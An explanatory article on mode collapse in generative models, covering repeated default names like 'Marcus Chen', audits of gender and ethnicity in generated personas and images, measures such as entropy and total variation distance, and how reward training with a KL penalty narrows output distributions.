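# Mode collapse in generative models and the reinforcement of demographic stereotypes

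## What mode collapse is and how it becomes a demographic problem

Mode collapse is the tendency of a generative model, an AI system that produces text, images or other content, to return only a few of the many valid outputs. Researchers first described it in image generators and now use the term for language models too. When a model generates people, each recurring person has a gender and an ethnicity, and often a job and a home town, so a loss of variety also changes which groups of people appear.

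In January 2026, Jochen Voss, a statistics lecturer at the University of Leeds, published a simple demonstration in a blog post titled *AI Names*. He gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "I need a name for xxx in a novel", replacing xxx with a role and telling the model to output only the name. He ran the prompt 100 times for each of nine roles. For "a software developer", all 100 answers were Marcus Chen. The table gives the counts for all nine roles.

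| Role in the request | Most frequent answer (out of 100) | Number of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| a software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | 1 |
| the protagonist's wife | Eleanor (80) | 6 |
| a woman living in York, UK | Eleanor Hartley (50) | 15 |
| a man living in York, UK | Thomas Hargreaves (35) | 22 |
| the protagonist's husband | Marcus (34) | 30 |
| a spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | 32 |
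| a travelling wizard | Aldric Wayfarer (18) | 49 |
| a plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | 46 |
| the protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | 55 |

Some characters in the lower rows vary less than they appear to. All 100 women from York were named Eleanor, with only the surname changing, and 99 of the 100 men were named Thomas. The plumber had 46 different full names, which makes him one of the more varied characters in the test by that measure, but all of them were men's names, and 47 of the 100 answers had the first name Frank. The amount of narrowing therefore depends on whether one counts full names, first names or genders.

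This is a small test of one model with one wording, and a result of 100 out of 100 could easily occur if the true probability were 97% or 98%. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that ChatGPT users also often get the name Marcus Chen for a software developer. In *The Ghost Couple*, however, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 thirty times for the biography of a fictional expert, such as a researcher or an author, and the name never appeared. The default name depends on the role and the wording as much as on the model.

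### Where the term comes from

For each request, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities form a distribution. A mode is a peak in that distribution, an output or cluster of similar outputs that is more probable than those around it. Photographs of dogs have many modes, perhaps one for each common breed and pose. A faithful model would produce all of them in roughly the right proportions.

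The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a kind of image generator that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for generated images. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same image. The later name describes the result. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the generator produces samples from only some of the data's several modes.

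Mode collapse happens easily because the basic discriminator rates images one at a time, so a convincing dog gets a top score even if the last thousand images showed the same dog. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains the problem by asking which network adapts to the other. If the discriminator adjusts fully to every version of the generator, the best generator reproduces the data. If the generator adjusts fully to every version of the discriminator, it does best by turning every random input into the single image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Ordinary training alternates small updates to the two networks, and the result is often closer to the second case. In a toy experiment that the tutorial reproduces, the data formed several separate clusters of points, and the generator produced one cluster at a time, switching whenever the discriminator learned to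 reject the current one. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common and produces many images with the same colours, or several views of one dog.

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from an AI safety company, extended the term to language models. It compared an early OpenAI model, davinci, with a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small peak at 42. The instruction-following version had a much taller peak at 97. The term later appeared in academic work, including Hamilton's *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), which collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that the newest kept producing characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary, even when the prompt asked for a different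 kind of author. These language models aren't trained against a discriminator, as a GAN's generator is, so the shared term describes a similar symptom without identifying its cause.

Model collapse has a similar name but is a different process from mode collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degeneration across generations of models, in which one generation's output pollutes the next one's training data. Rare content disappears first, because a finite sample of generated text will miss many individually improbable things, and the next model cannot learn what its data lack. In the late stage, the output has little variance and little resemblance to the original data. Model collapse therefore requires a succession of models, whereas mode collapse can affect a single model trained entirely on data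 from people.

### How a language model arrives at a name

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. In Voss's test, one draw might give "Marcus" and the next "Chen". The draw is the only random step, so if "Marcus" has a probability of 99.9%, almost all of a hundred separate conversations will begin with "Marcus".

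The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose only two names are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, or odds of nine to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 2, the odds fall to three to one, so the names come up 75% and 25% of the time. At 0.5, the odds rise to 81 to one, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely name approaches 100%. Assuming Voss kept one setting throughout, a temperature near zero can't explain the hundred Marcus Chens, because the plumber got more than one name.

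Raising the temperature does little to restore variety. A name with a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1 still comes up about 97% of the time at a temperature of 2, if there is only one alternative. A real vocabulary has many thousands of alternatives, most of them nonsense in context, and the higher temperature makes all of those likelier too. In Conjecture's post, the instruction-following model's stock answer barely changed at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before the model had produced any sensible alternative.

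That post compares a model at two stages of its development. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually vast amounts of it from the internet and books. To predict well, it has to match how often things occur in that text. If one name follows a certain phrase three times as often as another, the base model does best by giving it three times the probability. But a base model will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer, so developers put it through post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Post-training typically starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then trains it to favour the responses that human or automated judges prefer. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score, such as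 correct solutions to mathematics problems.

Much of the narrowing in language models happens during these later stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two fully post-trained assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Size alone does not seem to be responsible, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models are less diverse than smaller ones only after post-training.

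### Concentration, shift and stereotype exaggeration

When a model generates images or descriptions of people, calling it biased can mean several things, and the appropriate remedy depends on which is meant. Concentration is how much of the output falls on a few values, whichever values they are. Shift means that a group appears more or less often across occupations generally than it does in a reference distribution, which is the set of shares chosen for comparison, such as workforce statistics, the training data or equal shares. Stereotype exaggeration means that a group is most over-represented in the occupations where it is already common, so the differences between occupations grow.

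A hypothetical example shows how these can differ. Two occupations are the same size, and women make up 30% of the workforce in one and 70% in the other.

| Share of women | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 30% | 70% |
| Shift without exaggeration | 45% | 85% |
| Exaggeration without shift | 10% | 90% |
| Full concentration with neither | 100% | 0% |

A shift adds 15 points to both occupations and leaves the 40-point gap between them unchanged. Exaggeration doubles the gap to 80 points, while the overall share of women stays at half. The last row reverses the stereotype, with every member of occupation A a woman and every member of B a man. This output is as concentrated as possible, yet women still make up half of the total.

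Real models show all of these at once. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write more than 1.5 million personas for 41 occupations in the United States, then compared them with official labour statistics. Each persona described a fictional person, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. Gender showed extreme concentration. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each gave every persona in the typical occupation the same gender. The results for Black workers showed a shift, with their share about nine percentage points lower than in the workforce, averaged over all occupations and models. Asian workers were overrepresented, which is also a shift, and the excess was largest in occupations where they were already relatively common, which is exaggeration.

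The choice of reference distribution can change how biased a model appears. Women are 23% of American chefs, but even the model with the lowest share of women among its chefs depicted 59% as women. That is 36 percentage points above their share of the workforce, but only nine above an equal split. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a description of who holds these jobs, and explicitly not as an ideal.

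### One answer and a million answers

A novelist who asks a model once for a software developer's name and gets "Marcus Chen" has a plausible, usable answer, and nothing in that single answer could reveal a problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that, in training, measures that grade each output separately likewise cannot detect mode collapse, because the repeated outputs are good. The loss of variety shows up only when someone compares many outputs.

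Suppose a million people ask a model to invent a software developer, and it gives all of them a man named Marcus Chen. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 20.3% of the country's software developers in 2025, so a million developers drawn in proportion to the workforce would include about 203,000 women. The model's million include none. No individual user received a bad answer or can see the gap. A novelist with a favourite name repeats it only in their own books, but a widely used model repeats its default for everyone who doesn't think to override it.

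Repeated defaults also accumulate in public places. On Zenodo, an open research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records with nonexistent journals and false publication dates. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. The researchers had searched by journal title, not by her name, but they already knew the name from a separate test, in which one version of Claude used it in 66% of its biographies of fictional experts.

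A model's default can follow a stereotype or reverse it. Google's Gemini 2.5 made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, which fits a stereotype, but it also made 85% of its software developers women, more than four times the real share. Van der Linden and colleagues found that in 16% of occupation-model pairs, the majority gender in the output was the opposite of the majority in the workforce. Most of those reversals put women in jobs that men dominate.

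Marcus Chen is a mixed case. He is male, like most developers. Most readers will take his surname as Chinese, and Asian people make up 39.8% of American software developers. That is less than the White share of 51.9%, but more than five times the Asian share of all employed people, which is 7.5%. The name fits the common association of Asian people with software development better than it fits the largest group in the job. For other defaults, such as the spaceship pilot Kira Voss, there are no workforce statistics to compare against, and the only objection is that the name keeps recurring.

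## How concentration and stereotyping are measured

To audit a generative model, researchers send it the same request many times, record the name, gender or ethnicity of each person it generates, and summarise the counts. Each summary measure detects only certain faults. Suppose three models each generate 100 software developers, and the reference distribution is 20% women, close to the real American share. Model A produces 95 men and 5 women, Model B produces 5 men and 95 women, and Model C produces 80 men and 20 women but gives all the men one name and all the women another.

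| Measure | Reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 20% | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Share of the commonest gender | 80% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Entropy of gender, in bits | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Gap for women, in percentage points | 0 | −15 | +75 | 0 |
| Representation ratio for women | 1 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |

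### Concentration

The simplest measure is the share of the most common value, which is 95% for both A and B. It doesn't show how the other values are distributed. A model that uses one name half the time and fifty other names once each would score 50%, and so would a model that alternates between two names.

Shannon entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, takes every value into account:

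H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of outputs with value i, the sum runs over all values, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when every output has the same value and highest when all values are equally common. The maximum is 1 bit for two genders and 2 bits for four ethnic groups. In model A, men contribute 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.07 bits and women contribute 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 bits, for a total of 0.29. The reference has 0.72 bits, so model A's outputs are much less varied by gender than the workforce. Model B has the same entropy as model A, because the formula gives the same result whichever gender has the 95%.

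Names have far more possible values than genders, and a common shortcut is to divide the number of different names by the number of outputs. For model C this gives 2/100, or 0.02. However, the ratio falls as the sample grows, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. A model that draws evenly from 50 names will typically produce about 43 of them in 100 outputs, for a ratio of 0.43, and all 50 in 1,000 outputs, for a ratio of 0.05.

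The probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name avoids this problem, since its expected value is the same for any sample size. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, call it the Slop Ratio, after the slang word for low-quality AI output. It is a version of Simpson's index, a measure of concentration that ecologists use for species:

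SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of characters, and cᵢ is the number who have name i. The chance that the first character drawn has name i is cᵢ/N, and the chance that the second one does too is (cᵢ − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying the two and adding the results for all names gives the formula. For model C, the result is (80 × 79 + 20 × 19) / (100 × 99), or 68%. A model that never repeated a name would score zero. Model C therefore matches the workforce exactly on gender but is extremely repetitive, and a measure of gender alone would not reveal the repetition.

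Mozo Quesada and colleagues also split the ratio into two parts. One counts matches on names that made up at least 2% of the model's ordinary output, and the other counts matches on all other names. When a user forbids the model's most common names, the second part shows whether the model has started repeating different ones.

Measured concentration also depends on what counts as the same name. The study's main analysis uses full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne don't match. It leaves out characters identified only by a role, such as "the detective". Jochen Voss's hundred Eleanors from York would score 100% by first name but less than 40% by full name.

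### Distance from a reference distribution

The percentage-point gap is a group's share of the output minus its share of the reference distribution. It distinguishes models A and B, whose gaps for women are −15 and +75 points. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the output share by the reference share and calls the result the representation ratio. The ratio for women is 5/20, or 0.25, in model A and 95/20, or 4.75, in model B.

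A change in a small group's share can look very different as a percentage-point difference than as a ratio. A group that falls from 12% to 3% loses 9 points, and its ratio is 0.25. A group that falls from 78% to 69% also loses 9 points, but its ratio is 0.88. However, ratios for very small groups are unstable, because a handful of extra characters can double them.

Total variation distance combines the gaps for all groups into one number:

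TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

Here rᵢ is the reference share of group i. The result is the smallest fraction of the output that would have to change to match the reference. With gaps of −20, +5 and +15 points for three groups, it is 0.20, and with two groups it equals the size of either group's gap. Some researchers, including Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, leave out the half and add up the absolute gaps, which gives twice the total variation distance. Neither version shows which groups are over- or underrepresented, so it is best reported alongside the individual gaps.

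### Exaggeration across occupations

None of these numbers show whether model A underrepresents women in every job (a shift) or only in jobs that men already dominate (an exaggeration). Distinguishing the two requires a regression across many occupations.

For each occupation, let r be a group's real share and m its share of the model's output. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The regression finds the line that best fits all the occupations:

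logit(m) = α + β × logit(r)

A model that copied the workforce exactly would have an intercept, α, of 0 and a slope, β, of 1. Raising α to 0.5 while β stays at 1 increases the group's odds by the same factor in every occupation, so a share of 20% becomes 29% and 50% becomes 62%. Raising β to 2 while α stays at 0 exaggerates the differences between occupations, so a share of 20% becomes 6%, 80% becomes 94%, and 50% stays the same. A slope below 1 means that the model makes occupations more alike than they are.

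This definition differs slightly from one in percentage points. In the earlier example of two occupations, adding 15 points to both 30% and 70% leaves the distance between them unchanged but gives a slope of 1.14, because going from 70% to 85% multiplies the odds by more than going from 30% to 45% does.

van der Linden and colleagues took the approach from Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), who applied it to Google image searches for 45 occupations. Kay and colleagues compared the line above with a version that uses r itself in place of logit(r). That version traces an S-shaped curve, which can pull the output towards 0% and 100% at the ends. It fitted better, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). They read the intercept at 50% women and found that such an occupation would have about 45% women in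 its images.

For most ethnic groups, 50% is a poor place to read the intercept because few occupations have a share near it. Van der Linden and colleagues also use the S-shaped version, but they read the shift at the group's median share across occupations. This choice can reverse the sign of the measured shift. Asian workers were over-represented by 12 points on average, but three of the four models slightly under-represented them at the median occupation. The average included large excesses in jobs where Asian workers were already common, so some of the apparent shift in the simple gaps is exaggeration.

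Concentration can also produce a steep slope by itself. If a model assigns the majority gender to everyone in each occupation, the curve becomes a step and the slope has no upper limit. Most occupations in the persona audit were almost entirely one gender, so its gender slopes mainly reflect which gender each model defaulted to.

### Assigning gender and ethnicity

All these formulas start from counts of men, women and ethnic groups. The easiest way to get those counts is to ask the model to state each character's gender and ethnicity, as van der Linden and colleagues did for their personas, so that neither has to be guessed. But asking may change the output, since a model that has to fill in an ethnicity could behave differently from one that is only telling a story.

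Persona labels can also fail to match the categories in the official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so one worker can be both Hispanic and White. The models could also assign several labels, but they did so for fewer than 1% of personas. A persona labeled only "Hispanic" counts once, while many real Hispanic workers count twice. The audit's average gaps are −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers. These gaps would add up to zero if the categories covered everyone exactly once. They add up to −11, so part of the apparent shortage of White workers probably comes from the mismatch in categories.

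#### Names

Stories rarely state a character's ethnicity, so researchers infer it from the name. Shieh and colleagues used the records of 27.4 million Florida voters who had reported their own race. For each first name, they calculated the share of voters who reported each race. Of the voters named John, 88.0% were White, and of those named Priya, 68.2% were Asian. Each John in a story therefore counts as 0.88 of a White character, with the remainder divided among other groups. They used only first names because 91% of the models' responses gave only a first name. The method would therefore ignore the Chinese surname of a character called Marcus Chen.

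Splitting each character into fractions across groups gives better totals than assigning each one the most likely label. If ten people each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, counting fractions gives four Black people, while using the most likely label gives none. Dong and colleagues found that a commercial voter file that used the most likely label undercounted Black voters in North Carolina by 28.2%. A little over two-fifths of the error came from picking the most likely label, and the rest came from inaccurate probabilities. Keeping only confident predictions made the bias worse. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* reports that confidence thresholds for gender predictions similarly excluded a disproportionate number of people from Asian countries.

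The error rates of name-based tools vary widely between groups. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 people who had written social science articles and compared their answers with the classifications of several tools. The most popular gender tool was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but for 43% of Chinese women and, because it offers only two options, for every non-binary person. Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet removes much of the information about gender, so a masculine name and a feminine one can both become Zhang Wei. For race, even the best tool misclassified between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, compared with fewer than 10% of White scholars.

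When race is inferred from surnames, marriage causes additional errors, mostly for women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a method that combines first name, surname and neighbourhood on voters in six states. It correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, largely because women who marry across racial lines often take their husband's surname. Among Asian women in North Carolina who had done so, using their earlier surname raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40.1%.

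An invented character has no true ethnicity, so a tool that infers ethnicity from names can only give an association, roughly what a reader might assume. The tool's errors matter when a study compares those associations with a workforce whose members stated their own race. A tool that misses half of all real Black scholars would also find too few Black people in a perfectly representative set of names. It would be fairer to run the names of real workers through the same tool and compare the results.

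The tool's results also depend heavily on the records behind it. According to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, first-name data from mortgage applications heavily over-represent White people and under-represent Black and Hispanic people. The Florida records are closer to the national population, with every group within five percentage points of its Census share. But they have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so Shieh and colleagues used names from Wikipedia for those groups.

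A better source for first names became available in April 2026, when the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) provided national counts of first names by race. The full files, in *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, contain the 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames held by at least 100 people. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) estimates that each list covers about 90% of the population and finds that the cutoff disproportionately removes names common in communities of immigrant origin.

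These lists work even less well for fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that only 52% of the characters in ordinary English-language stories had a first name that appeared in 128 years of American birth-name records. The lists can't provide shares for a name that no real person has.

#### Faces

Audits of image models usually rely on software that estimates gender and race from a face. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three such tools on faces generated from prompts that specified both, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace and CLIP identified the specified race 95–96% of the time and the specified gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace was correct 88% of the time for race and 93% for gender. These faces may be unusually easy to classify, since an explicit prompt is likely to produce people whose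 race and gender are unambiguous.

Gender classifiers can be far less accurate on some images than on others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested them on faces generated from prompts with positive and negative descriptions. DeepFace classified at least 98.5% of the men correctly in every condition. For women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image model, it classified 68.7% correctly when the prompt said "happy" but only 11.3% when it said "unhappy". An audit that relied on DeepFace could therefore report a shortage of women even when the image model had generated many.

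*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to classify 8,100 images, and 76.4% were labelled as men. The paper argues that classifier error could produce that figure from an even split only if it were implausibly large and all in one direction. The size is the stronger argument, since the results for unhappy women suggest that errors could run in one direction. To get 76.4% from an even split, DeepFace would have to mistake more than half of all women for men, which would cause about 13 errors in a random sample of 50 images. One of the study's authors checked 50 images by eye and disagreed with DeepFace on two.

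Backgrounds can also mislead a classifier if it learns to associate cars with men, for example. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore cropped each image to the person before using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to classify the person's gender. They discarded images that contained no one with a recognisable gender or that showed both men and women, and kept about 2.3 million of 3.2 million. For each prompt, they then calculated the share of the remaining images that were classified as female. The results cover only people the model could classify as male or female.

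#### Human annotation

Researchers usually check the software against human judgement, but people have stereotypes of their own. Kay and colleagues had three people label every search result and kept the majority answer. For firefighters, the annotators reached a majority on only 64% of the images. Most of these showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some annotators frequently labelled as male, and the researchers dropped the occupation. They also dropped hairdressers, because too many images included a client and asking annotators to pick out the hairdresser would have invited them to use the stereotype under study.

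### Choosing the reference distribution

Suppose 25% of the software developers a model generates are Asian. The table compares that share with three possible references, using workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2025.

| Reference distribution | Asian share | Gap for the model |
|---|---|---|
| American software developers | 39.8% | −14.8 points |
| All employed Americans | 7.5% | +17.5 points |
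| Equal shares for four ethnic groups | 25% | 0 |

Using the workforce in each occupation as the benchmark treats accuracy as the goal. That suits a company that wants realistic test users, but it also gives a perfect score to outputs that faithfully copy past discrimination. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that such copying can make existing inequalities seem natural. Workforce statistics also leave out some groups. The tables these researchers used have no non-binary category and no figures for combinations such as Black women.

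Shieh and colleagues use the US Census to compare characters in stories with the general population. They judge that groups should appear in proportion to their numbers, whatever jobs they hold now. Stories about friends or couples have no obvious workforce to use as a reference instead. Census data covers only one country, so it fits prompts about Americans but not a request from Nigeria or Japan.

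Comparing output with the training data shows only whether the model has added a distortion or passed on an existing one. This helps in finding the cause, but it is a weak standard of fairness because a model could reproduce very skewed data exactly and score perfectly. The comparison also requires access to the training data, which many companies keep private.

Using equal shares as the target assumes that every group is equally entitled to appear, regardless of its size. This target is close to the population for two genders, but with many ethnic groups it gives a group that makes up 1% of the population the same share as one that makes up half. It also changes whenever a researcher merges or splits a category. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of image audits, found that researchers who compare images by their numerical representations often adopt equal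 shares without good justification.

### Sample size, wording and separate conversations

For a share p in a sample of n outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 images and a share near 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points either way, as in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Of that paper's 80 combinations of model and occupation, 16 could not be distinguished from an even split. Van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 personas per occupation from three of their four models, which reduces the margin to about one point. Measures based on names need care when a model seldom names its characters. In the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, one model's Slop Ratio rested on only roughly 30 named characters, and they left it out of their averages.

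A claim about exaggeration in general depends on the number of occupations sampled, and more output per occupation cannot make up for having few. The persona audit covers 41. Two versions of its regression for women in GPT-4's output gave nearly the same intercept, −0.14 and −0.13, but standard errors of 0.226 and 0.006. The smaller standard error is about what one would expect from treating hundreds of thousands of personas as independent observations. The paper reports this version as its main result, so its very small p-values overstate how certain it is that the pattern would hold for other occupations.

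The effect of a prompt's wording is harder to account for, because no formula gives its margin of error. van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed prompt and acknowledge that small paraphrases can change the outcome. Girrbach and colleagues rotated five openings, "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague", and found that the changes caused no significant skew towards either gender. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of emotions in generated faces, replacing an emotion word with a near-synonym left the shares of genders and races almost identical. Both results come from image models, and neither rules out larger effects from bigger changes to a prompt. Names seem more sensitive to wording, judging by Marcus Chen's absence from the biographies of experts.

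Finally, each request needs its own conversation. If someone asks for 100 developers in one conversation, the earlier ones affect the later ones. The model may avoid names it has already used or even out the genders, and the list will look more varied than what 100 separate users would get. For this reason, van der Linden and colleagues started a new conversation for each persona. They also kept each model's default temperature, to stay close to what ordinary users receive.

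## Why narrowing a distribution changes who appears in it

Suppose 90% of nurses are women, and someone has to guess the gender of nurses they have never met. Always guessing "woman" is the most accurate strategy, and is right 90% of the time. Guessing at random, with a 90% chance of "woman" and a 10% chance of "man", is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But in a group of a hundred nurses, always guessing "woman" leaves out the ten men, while guessing at random keeps the proportions roughly right.

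Which of these a language model does depends on how training scores it. A base model learns to match the shares in its training text because its loss for each word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If 90% of the nurses in the text are women and the model gives "she" a probability of 90%, its average loss is 0.33. Raising the probability to 99% reduces the loss slightly for each woman but increases it greatly for each man, and the average rises to 0.47.

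Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the probability that two independent answers coincide, the same idea as the Slop Ratio. They proved that a model's value can differ from that of its training distribution by at most the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Training a model to imitate examples pushes that divergence towards zero, so with enough data the model's variety must match its target's. With too little data, the model can end up either less varied or more varied than its target. Imitating examples therefore has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, although a model that imitates narrow examples will become narrow.

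### What reward training does to probabilities

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning use a different score. Each answer receives a reward, and training raises the average reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) points out that a model can maximise this average by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. If ten answers tie for the top score, putting all the probability on one of them is still optimal, so the objective gives the model no reason to keep producing the other nine.

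To counter this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is typically the model as it stood before reward training. (The reference model is separate from the reference distribution that an audit uses for comparison.) With π₀(y) as the reference model's probability for an answer and π(y) as the trained model's, the quantity to maximise is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

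The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to the regression slope β in the previous section.

To find the optimum, consider moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. Adding a little probability to answer y changes J at the rate R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise a transfer from a low-rate answer to a high-rate one would increase J. So ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must equal R(y)/β plus a constant, which gives:

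π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Training multiplies the odds of one output over another by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. The table shows this for two names that start at 60% and 40%.

| Reward advantage | β | First name | Second name |
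|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 for the first name | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 for the first name | 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 for the second name | 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.1 for the second name | 0.1 | 36% | 64% |

The same formula has led researchers to opposite conclusions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that common settings make collapse the correct solution. In their example, β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴³) times as likely, so no user will ever see the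 other, even though its probability is still above zero.

GX-Chen and colleagues also treat the case in which all acceptable answers earn the same reward, as when a program marks mathematics solutions right or wrong. The exponential factor is then 1, so the acceptable answers keep the same odds relative to one another as in the reference model. If the reference model gave one correct answer a much higher probability than the others, the trained model will too, whatever the value of β.

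The argument assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. It also depends on the settings, since a larger penalty weight β makes the optimum more varied but also produces more low-reward answers. "Designed to mode collapse" is a fair description of a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards, but the formula doesn't lead to collapse in general.

In practice, training can also narrow a model's output when the theoretical optimum would not. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, for random personas with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, more than 10% of the personas were called Astrid. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has the same theoretical optimum. They rewarded only correct formatting, so every well-formed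 persona received the same score, whatever its name. According to the formula, the relative odds of the names should not have changed, but the personas became less diverse, especially when the model trained on its own newly generated output. A likely reason is that each round of less varied output becomes the training data for the next.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to an earlier cause, the aim of maximising average reward. In this account, the penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully to balance the two. The argument differs from that of GX-Chen and colleagues mostly in emphasis, since both predict severe narrowing when the penalty is weak.

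### Typicality bias

Marcus is no better a name for a software developer than Daniel, so a judge's preference for one over the other still needs explaining. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easier to process.

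A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of familiarity, because the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where R_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (They include a noise term as well, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels.) Putting this reward into the optimum turns exp(α ln π₀(y)/β) into π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contained π₀(y) once, so the result is:

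π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal merit, relative probability depends only on π₀(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so likely answers become more likely at the expense of unlikely ones. A smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, increases the effect. This is the same operation as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers rather than one token at a time. The change is also permanent, because training builds it into the model's probabilities.

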